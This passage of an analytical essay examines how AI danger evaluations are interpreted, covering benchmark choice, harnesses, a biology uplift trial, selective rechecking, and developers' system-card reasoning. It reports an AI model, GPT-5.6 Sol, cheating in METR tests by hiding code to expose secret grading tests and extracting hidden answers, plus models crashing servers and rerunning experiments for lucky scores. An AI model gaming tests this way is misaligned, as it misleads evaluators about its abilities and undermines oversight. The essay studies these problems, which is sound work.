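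Someone assessing Astra's danger could therefore report a perfect score on the old tasks or a success rate of about two in five on the new ones. The old tasks make Astra look more dangerous, but they also make its lead over Sol look smaller. Astra's score is 1.3 times Sol's on the old tasks, where it could score no higher, and seven times Sol's on the new ones. American estimates of how far the Chinese developer DeepSeek trails depend just as much on the choice of benchmarks.

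The number of attempts a model is allowed can also affect the conclusion. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. Astra's lead barely changes, from 32 percentage points to 31. But Sol failed about four times as often as Astra with one attempt and about 40 times as often with four. The right number of attempts to allow depends on the attacker. Someone studying a copied program on their own computer can try as often as they like, whereas someone attacking a monitored network might get caught the first time.

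An evaluator also has to summarise many results in one number. OpenAI reports a model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, a mathematical model of danger testing, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) likewise use the highest level of danger that any test detects, because evaluators want to notice new dangers as early as possible. They point out that using the median would change the distribution of estimates. The maximum makes sense for safety, since an attacker would use the best setting. But scores are noisy, so the highest of several tends to be a little too high, and trying more settings makes this worse.

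### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, here the length of software task the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

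METR normally scores a detected cheating attempt as a failure. It also published what happens under two other rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A reader looking for reassurance would choose the figure of 11.3 hours, while an alarmed reader would choose 270 hours, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lower figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

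Both readers probably want to know how long a task Sol could finish honestly. When a model steals an answer, testers don't find out whether it could have solved the problem on its own. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes it could. If METR caught all the cheating, these two ways of scoring give a rough lower and upper estimate of Sol's honest ability on these tasks. If METR missed some, even the lower estimate of 11.3 hours could be too high.

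Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The missing data is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to the conclusion. Relying on the trend also makes it harder to recognise a model that breaks it, which is the kind of model it is most important for a danger test to catch.

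Whether a success achieved by cheating should count depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. They searched CAISI's old test records and found that in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs from one internal hacking benchmark, a model had succeeded by cheating. The models had crashed the server by overloading it, rather than exploiting the intended flaw. These successes don't measure the models' skill at exploiting that flaw, but crashing the server would achieve the goal of an attacker who wanted it offline.

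At that rate, changing the rule for cheating would move the benchmark score by about five percentage points. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, Hamin and Edelman found a rate of only 0.3 per cent. These rates are minimums, because a search can miss cheating. Sol's estimate changed by a factor of more than 20 because Sol cheated on long tasks, which most influence a long time horizon.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

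ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out without instructions. In September 2026, the foundation that runs it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the games). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at a cost of about $19,000.

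The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. They preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so the model doesn't lose track of them. These features affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best score on the Standard harness.

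OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra's release. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI turned on the two memory features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize replies that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

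A reader looking for reassurance would compare Astra's score of 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, although the two figures measure different things. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. An alarmed reader would cite the score of 99.9 per cent and conclude that Astra learns as well as a person. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is fair for its result with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

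The higher score is the better guide to what a customer or attacker could do with Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, any developer can use the same memory features. The Standard harness is better for measuring how much Astra improved on Sol, because ARC Prize tested both models with it. Sol scored 7.8 per cent.

On its launch page, OpenAI compared Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. It disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used a different harness, but many news reports, including one by TNW, repeated the comparison without that caveat. The comparison makes Astra's score look about 13 times as high as Sol's, but on the same harness it was eight times as high. OpenAI had shown in July that its memory features nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so part of the apparent improvement came from the settings. The launch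 page doesn't show why OpenAI published the mismatched comparison.

Other companies' models may benefit just as much from custom harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, claims to have reached 99.95 per cent with Claude Opus 5, a model whose official score is 30.16 per cent. If that is right, a near-perfect score with a custom harness does little to distinguish Astra from a model that scored half as much with the Standard harness.

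### A biology trial with nine successes

The 153-participant laboratory trial published in February 2026 can also be read in several ways. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

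The main outcome, which the investigators had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). If one more person in the AI group had succeeded, the rates would have been almost identical.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. Given how few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

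#### When a result becomes significant

The AI group did best at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The P value, which is the probability of seeing an advantage at least that large if AI made no difference, was 0.059. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the P value is below 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the P value fell to 0.025. The result was therefore significant only when the analysis excluded people who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

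Both P values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit from AI. A two-sided test also checks whether AI made people worse. For the 128 regular attenders, it gives a P value of about 0.0504, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance. Each of these choices is defensible, and the evidence is almost equally strong on either side of the threshold.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI reduced the chance of success. The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

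A reader who finds the results reassuring would quote 5.2 against 6.6 per cent and say that AI did not help. An alarmed reader would quote the 1.4-fold increase and add that the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators monitored. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reached a late step in a task had already completed the earlier ones, so the results are not independent.

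The data suggest that models from mid-2025 probably gave novices a modest benefit on individual tasks, and that a benefit greater than about 2.6-fold was unlikely. They do not establish whether AI helps people complete the whole process. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine.

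After the trial ended, the investigators cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original, because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. The change could have looked suspicious, but the investigators still didn't know who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the new figure to favour either group. Pre-specification, or fixing the analysis before seeing the results, works on the same principle.

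### What happens when many teams analyse the same data

These AI cases show how much the answer can vary within one study, but not how much independent teams would disagree. Social scientists have studied this by giving many teams the same data, as Silberzahn and colleagues did in the 2018 project *Many Analysts, One Data Set*. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, Auspurg and Brüderl later reanalysed that project. Their work supports the case for defining exactly what one wants to estimate before starting, because teams that seem to disagree may be answering different questions, just as METR's three scoring rules measure different things.

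*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger study, in which 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programmes. Their estimates ranged from large negative to large positive effects. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 per cent of the variation in the results remained unexplained. Knowing a team's choices may therefore not be enough to predict its result.

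#### Did the researchers' politics matter?

Before the teams started work, the organisers had asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) used their answers to look for political bias in 1,253 statistical models from 71 of the teams. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After adjusting for factors such as the researchers' academic disciplines, the difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by new arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

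The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Borjas and Breznau acknowledge. Only nine teams opposed immigration. Nobody can assign political views at random, so something else about the teams might explain the difference in their estimates. The difference was also small before the adjustments, with an average estimate of 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it.

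In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl reproduced the original study's figures but argued that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the theory. Once they corrected the error, the effect was no longer statistically significant. According to a blog post about their work, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they tried 84 models and found a significant effect in only three, all of which used that study's main choices.

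Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that their conclusions needed no correction. In their original paper, they had tried 883 models of their own and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a looser standard of significance. In a June preprint of the reply, they also pointed out that their critics had checked more than ten studies and judged every one unreliable, and suggested that the critics might be biased. Even if the critics are biased, that doesn't settle whether the analysis should have included the four teams.

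Both sides tested whether the result held under other reasonable analyses, and they got opposite answers largely because they chose different analyses. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the study is weak evidence that researchers' politics changed their results. The wide range of results that Breznau and colleagues found does not depend on which side is right.

### Checking only the unwelcome results

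A manager who orders repeats of only the unwelcome runs can greatly bias the result. Suppose a model is exactly at a capability threshold and exceeds it in half of test runs. A team that runs the test once and reports the result has a 50 per cent chance of reporting that the model exceeded the threshold.

Now suppose that the team would rather not find an excess. When a run exceeds the threshold, someone suspects a fault and repeats the run, and the second result stands. When a run falls below the threshold, everyone accepts it. The team now reports an excess only if two runs in a row exceed the threshold, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of the time. A team that wanted to find an excess could repeat only the runs that fell below the threshold, and it would then report an excess 75 per cent of the time.

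More generally, if p is the chance that a single run exceeds the threshold, repeating only the high results gives a reported rate of p², and repeating only the low ones gives 1 − (1 − p)²:

| Chance that one run exceeds the threshold | Reported excess with no repeats | Repeat only high results | Repeat only low results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 96% |

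Every run in this example is carried out honestly, and each repeat looks like good caution. If the team repeated every run and kept the second result, the rate would stay at 50 per cent, so the bias comes from deciding whether to repeat a run after seeing its result. A team could openly require two high results in a row, which would also reduce false alarms. But readers are misled if they think the reported result comes from a single run.

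Reading the logs selectively can create the same bias. An evaluator who checks only the successful runs for cheating will tend to report too low a score, because broken tools in the failed runs go unnoticed. Checking only the failed runs for broken tools tends to make the score too high.

OpenAI's launch page for Astra shows how hard it is for outsiders to detect unequal checking. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

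TNW thinks the changes mostly favoured OpenAI, but its examples are mixed. OpenAI briefly cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, from 4.2 to 2 per cent before restoring it. OpenAI also lowered a competitor's mathematics score. But it raised two of Anthropic's health scores and roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one hacking test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. The archived pages prove that OpenAI changed what it published. To show that it checked unwelcome figures more carefully than favourable ones, an investigator would also need to know which figures it rechecked but didn't change.

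## How developers' interests affect their conclusions

A developer wants customers to see its model as highly capable, and it usually wants to sell the model without waiting for new safeguards. In its February 2026 launch post for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic advertised the highest scores on several benchmarks and a safety profile "as good as, or better than, any other frontier model". Both claims can be true, but the skills that raise a model's coding scores also help it automate AI research, which Anthropic's policy treats as dangerous beyond a certain point. The company therefore has a reason to push hard for the best performance on coding benchmarks and to make only an ordinary effort when testing whether the model can automate AI research.

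### What a company gains from each answer

A low danger rating lets a developer launch earlier, build fewer safeguards and turn away fewer customers. Pressure to launch quickly can weaken a test even when nobody prefers a particular result. Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 that staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but it warned that rushed teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

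A high rating can also help a developer, because it advertises a powerful product and can support a policy position. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was heading quickly towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Frightening test results make that argument more persuasive.

A finding that a model is dangerous can also justify hindering competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, including filters that block help with building frontier language models. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic had both safety and commercial reasons to add these filters, so an outsider can't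 tell from the filters which mattered more.

These interests don't show that anyone distorted a conclusion, and some of Anthropic's testing choices make a reassuring result less likely. Anthropic tests several saved versions of each model, including some without safety training, and for many dangerous capabilities it reports the highest score among them.

### Strong scores and claims of safety

Developers have had trouble explaining their reassuring conclusions since the early biology tests. In January 2024 OpenAI published a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Half used GPT-4 and the internet, and half used the internet alone. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Because OpenAI had measured many outcomes, it applied a stricter threshold for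 statistical significance to each, and neither gain met it. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the overall gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant without the correction. Scientists routinely use the correction to guard against false discoveries, but it also makes them more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a danger test. The study is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is long obsolete, but it shows how a standard statistical practice can make a reassuring result more likely without anyone intending it.

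By 2025 the developers had a different problem, because their models were scoring well on the tests. In June of that year, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued that the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly did not support their conclusions. A test can help rule out a dangerous capability only if some other score would have led to the opposite conclusion. If a model scores low, readers can guess that a high score would have worried the developer. But if it scores high and the developer still rules out the danger, the developer has to explain why the test exaggerates the danger or what higher score would have changed its mind.

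His biology example was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On three of them o3 matched or substantially beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation". OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and so not yet over its High threshold, but it didn't explain how it had decided that o3 was below the threshold. In the cyber example, OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous abilities partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system had solved 70 per cent of them without internet access, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

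OpenAI had a plausible defence. A model that does well on troubleshooting questions may not help with real laboratory work, as the 2026 trial with novices later suggested. Stein-Perlman complained that the companies left readers to work out this kind of argument for themselves.

Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation was hiding how capable the models were. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had got 0.51 from the model before it. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admitted that he had picked these examples because they were bad, so they can't show how common the problem is. DeepMind's correction also made its model look more dangerous, which a company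 trying only to reassure people would have avoided.

One of his smaller findings is harder to excuse. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said a set of biology questions was too easy to count as valid evidence for ruling out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, it used the questions again and stated that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier verdict. This proves that Anthropic changed what it told readers about the evidence, but not that its conclusion about Claude 4 would otherwise have been different.

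#### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, published in October 2025. They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have overturned its conclusion.

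Developers also differed in what they left out of their reports. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, whereas no test in the Gemini report met more than five of 19.

Some of the omissions affect how dangerous a model looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six tests, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it performed well. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on one virology test, because the humans had taken a harder version.

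OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the same virology test, in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 per cent, which suggests no progress. On the harder version, where the model must pick every correct answer, the test's creators later measured 44 per cent for o3 and 35 per cent for o1, an improvement that readers of OpenAI's report would have missed. The creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after that report, so OpenAI can't be accused of ignoring it.

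Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports, so many others were probably worse. But their ratings measured what developers disclosed, and a company can reason well but document its reasoning badly. Applying the criteria also required judgement, and Reed and colleagues thought reasonable observers might disagree with some of the ratings.

### When the tests run out

By 2026 Anthropic had become much more open about the problem that Stein-Perlman described. In the Opus 4.6 card, it explained which tests no longer counted and admitted that its case for ruling out biological danger was less clear than it would like. It called its argument on AI research "more tenuous than for any previous model". This answers the complaint about missing explanations, but the reason Anthropic gave was that most of the objective tests were no longer useful.

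The threshold in question was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 beat most of the scores below which Anthropic could simply have ruled out that ability. On one task, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast with an experimental scaffold and 190 times as fast with the usual one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work.

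Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that each had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it summarised the result as 0 out of 16.

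Anthropic had some reason to question these answers. Several of the five had also made inconsistent statements, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. But the card mentions no similar conversation with the other eleven, some of whom may have misread the question in the opposite direction. Following up with only the five could reduce their number but never increase it, which is the same bias a team introduces when it repeats only the unwelcome test runs.

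METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found further problems. Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly withdrew their original answer, so METR thought it inaccurate to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It expected Anthropic to correct this. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and these gave it no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

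The answer options were a bigger flaw. The lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", which meant anything under 50 per cent. All 16 could have put the chance of crossing a danger threshold at 40 per cent, which is far from a low risk, and Anthropic would still have reported zero.

The follow-up changed the headline figure, but it is less certain that it changed the decision. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance and expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most of the company's research teams, so it might have reached the same verdict with five positive answers out of 16. Crossing the threshold would also have required little more of Anthropic. Its policy at the time called for a certain level of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a published case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable. Anthropic had already decided to publish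 a report of that kind, so it had less to gain from a negative verdict than the word "threshold" suggests.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the survey again but did not question anyone afterwards:

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it likely, or gave it a 50% chance, within three months | 3 | 4 |
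| Follow-up | All five of these | None |

Anthropic published the raw answers this time, but added that it suspected the numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had before. That suspicion may be right, but it isn't evidence, and it is based on an earlier follow-up that questioned respondents on only one side.

The two sets of raw answers are also very similar, although Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because the samples are tiny and the respondents may have differed. Still, if a much better model gets about the same answers, the survey does little to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. That equally weakens the five positive answers as evidence of danger and the rest as evidence of safety.

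#### Can staff judge what a model does for them?

METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own experiment. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

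That result was soon out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a second experiment, in which programmers from the original group seemed to be about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the new figures unreliable because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, or held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, but it thought the tools had probably become more helpful. The second experiment changes the estimate of how useful AI is, but it gives no new reason to trust people's impressions of their own speed.

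These trials raise the unexpected possibility that Anthropic's staff overrated Opus 4.6 in the survey, as the programmers in the first trial overrated AI. If so, the model was further from replacing a researcher than their answers implied. But estimating how much faster one works with AI is different from predicting what a model could do with three more months of engineering, so people who overestimate the first may not overestimate the second.

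Anthropic's staff also estimated how much the models increased their productivity. For Opus 4.6, their answers ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or twice as much output. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a figure of four times as much output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what this figure means and how far Anthropic endorses it. Read literally, it means that the model helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour. The essay argues that a gain of that size would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

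A fourfold productivity gain is useful in advertising but awkward as a safety finding. Anthropic reconciles the gain with a low danger rating by arguing that doubling each person's output would fall well short of doubling the pace of research, because extra effort brings diminishing returns and progress also depends on things like computing power. The argument is sensible, and it implies that the productivity figure is not a measure of danger and that the low danger rating is not a reason to dismiss the figure.

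### Moving the threshold

A developer can also change its conclusion by changing what counts as dangerous. To evaluate Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The protocols were scored on an expert rubric for up to 18 critical failures. In earlier rounds, an average below 4.5 failures would have been an important warning. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered that threshold to 1.8 because it thought requiring fewer failures to trigger the warning better reflected how hard it is to turn a protocol into physical work.

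People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the change did not affect the conclusion. But a later model that produced three failures would have triggered the old warning and not the new one. The trend across models is also hard to interpret because the trials differed in length. Participants averaged 8.4 failures in two days with Opus 4, 5.6 in four days with Opus 4.5, and 6.6 in three days with Opus 4.6. The increase from 5.6 to 6.6 may be due to the shorter trial.

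A change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons had more effect. The threshold in the Mythos Preview card covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave significant help by making people more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording to match what it had meant.

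By the time of the Mythos 5 card in June, a model crossed the threshold only if it could functionally substitute for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". That is very close to significant help, so Anthropic would have found it much harder to conclude that the model fell below the threshold under the old wording.

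Anthropic had announced in April that it intended to rewrite the rule, and it added new filters on advanced biology to Fable 5 even though it had judged the underlying model to be below the threshold. Both facts count against the theory that it rewrote the rule to escape an obligation. But anyone who compares only the verdicts will think successive models passed the same test. In September, Anthropic again judged a new model, Mythos 5.1, to be below this threshold.

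#### Judgement by one person

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not automate AI research, mainly from its experience of using the model at work. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the safety policy, made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was progressing. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to explain the basis for this judgement to outsiders, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best.

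These examples are evidence that the model lacked scientific judgement. But Anthropic selected them because it thought they were representative, and a reader can't check that without seeing the model's successes too.

Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Under its policy, a doubling of the pace of progress crosses the threshold if AI caused it. Most of that range is above two, so whether the threshold was crossed depended on the cause. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to factors other than AI doing the research. Outsiders can't easily test that explanation because the company has the records of what people and AI each did.

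For some later models, Anthropic relied on comparisons with models it had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not surpass the company's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with Fable 5, which was already rated as very low risk for misalignment. This approach saves work and is logical, since a weaker model should not have an ability that a stronger one lacks. But if Anthropic misjudged the stronger model, the later assessments repeat the mistake. Mythos 5 did advance the frontier, so Anthropic assessed it afresh, and METR reached a consistent conclusion in its outside testing.

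### How developers defend their conclusions

Developers answer some of these criticisms by noting that they often accept a higher risk rating without proof. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical and biological weapons, although it finds it hard to be fully confident of this. OpenAI took a similar approach in August when it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for Astra.

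The practice solves part of the problem with rule-out arguments, because the developer no longer needs to prove a negative before adding safeguards. It is easier to follow when the safeguards already exist, as they did for Mythos 5, than when a higher rating would delay a launch. It also makes the ratings less informative, because "High" may mean that testers demonstrated a dangerous ability or only that they couldn't exclude one. Critics therefore misread the rating when they quote it as proof of danger.

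Developers also cite security as a reason for disclosing so little. An attacker could learn something from a detailed biology question, and future models can learn the answers to a test that is published in full. Reed and colleagues accept this reasoning. They suggest publishing one question with the pathogen removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, and letting an independent party see the rest and confirm that the testing was sound. Security is a weaker excuse for not stating which results would have changed the conclusion, because a developer can say, without revealing any questions, that a score of 80 per cent would have worried it.

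Outside review has improved one of Anthropic's arguments. METR examined non-public evidence, including the survey questions, behind the company's February 2026 report on the risk of automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original evidence alone.

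METR changed its view because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence about the model, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release it. Relying on public use would reveal a dangerous model only after customers had it. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but did not. METR still wants future agreements to drop the general veto.

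In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for making release decisions had broken down. He considered every other developer's system worse. He and METR both separate the quality of an argument from the truth of its conclusion, which critics of system cards often fail to do. A poor argument for ruling out a risk leaves the risk unknown, and the model may still be harmless.

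### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger of Mythos?

Critics accused Anthropic of overstating the danger of Mythos Preview. The company reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive use. Sceptics saw this as advertising, since a product sounds more powerful when its maker is afraid to sell it.

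The incentive is real, but withholding a model also means giving up sales, so the decision is some evidence that Anthropic believed its warning. That evidence would be weaker if the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone or expected to earn more from a few large customers.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests are more useful because its staff don't sell Mythos. The model's success on The Last Ones, an undefended simulated network, supports Anthropic's claim of a real advance in hacking. It does not confirm the most alarming part of the announcement, that Mythos can find unknown flaws in operating systems, because the test did not involve searching for them. The model's failure on Cooling Tower is also weak evidence for sceptics, since it never reached the industrial equipment.

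Some of the disagreement is about whether Mythos was exceptional. Epoch AI noted that GPT-5.5 had similar benchmark scores, which undermines any suggestion that only Anthropic had such a model. The similar scores don't show whether Anthropic's warning was too strong, because both models could be dangerous.

The dispute is especially hard to settle because Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability. Anthropic noted this in the Opus 4.6 card, along with the fact that the model had already saturated its cyber tests. When Anthropic then restricted Mythos Preview, it stated that the policy had not required this. The decision may well have been right, but Anthropic had published no standard beforehand that outsiders could use to check whether it would have restricted a less newsworthy model with the same results.

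## How governments put pressure on their evaluators

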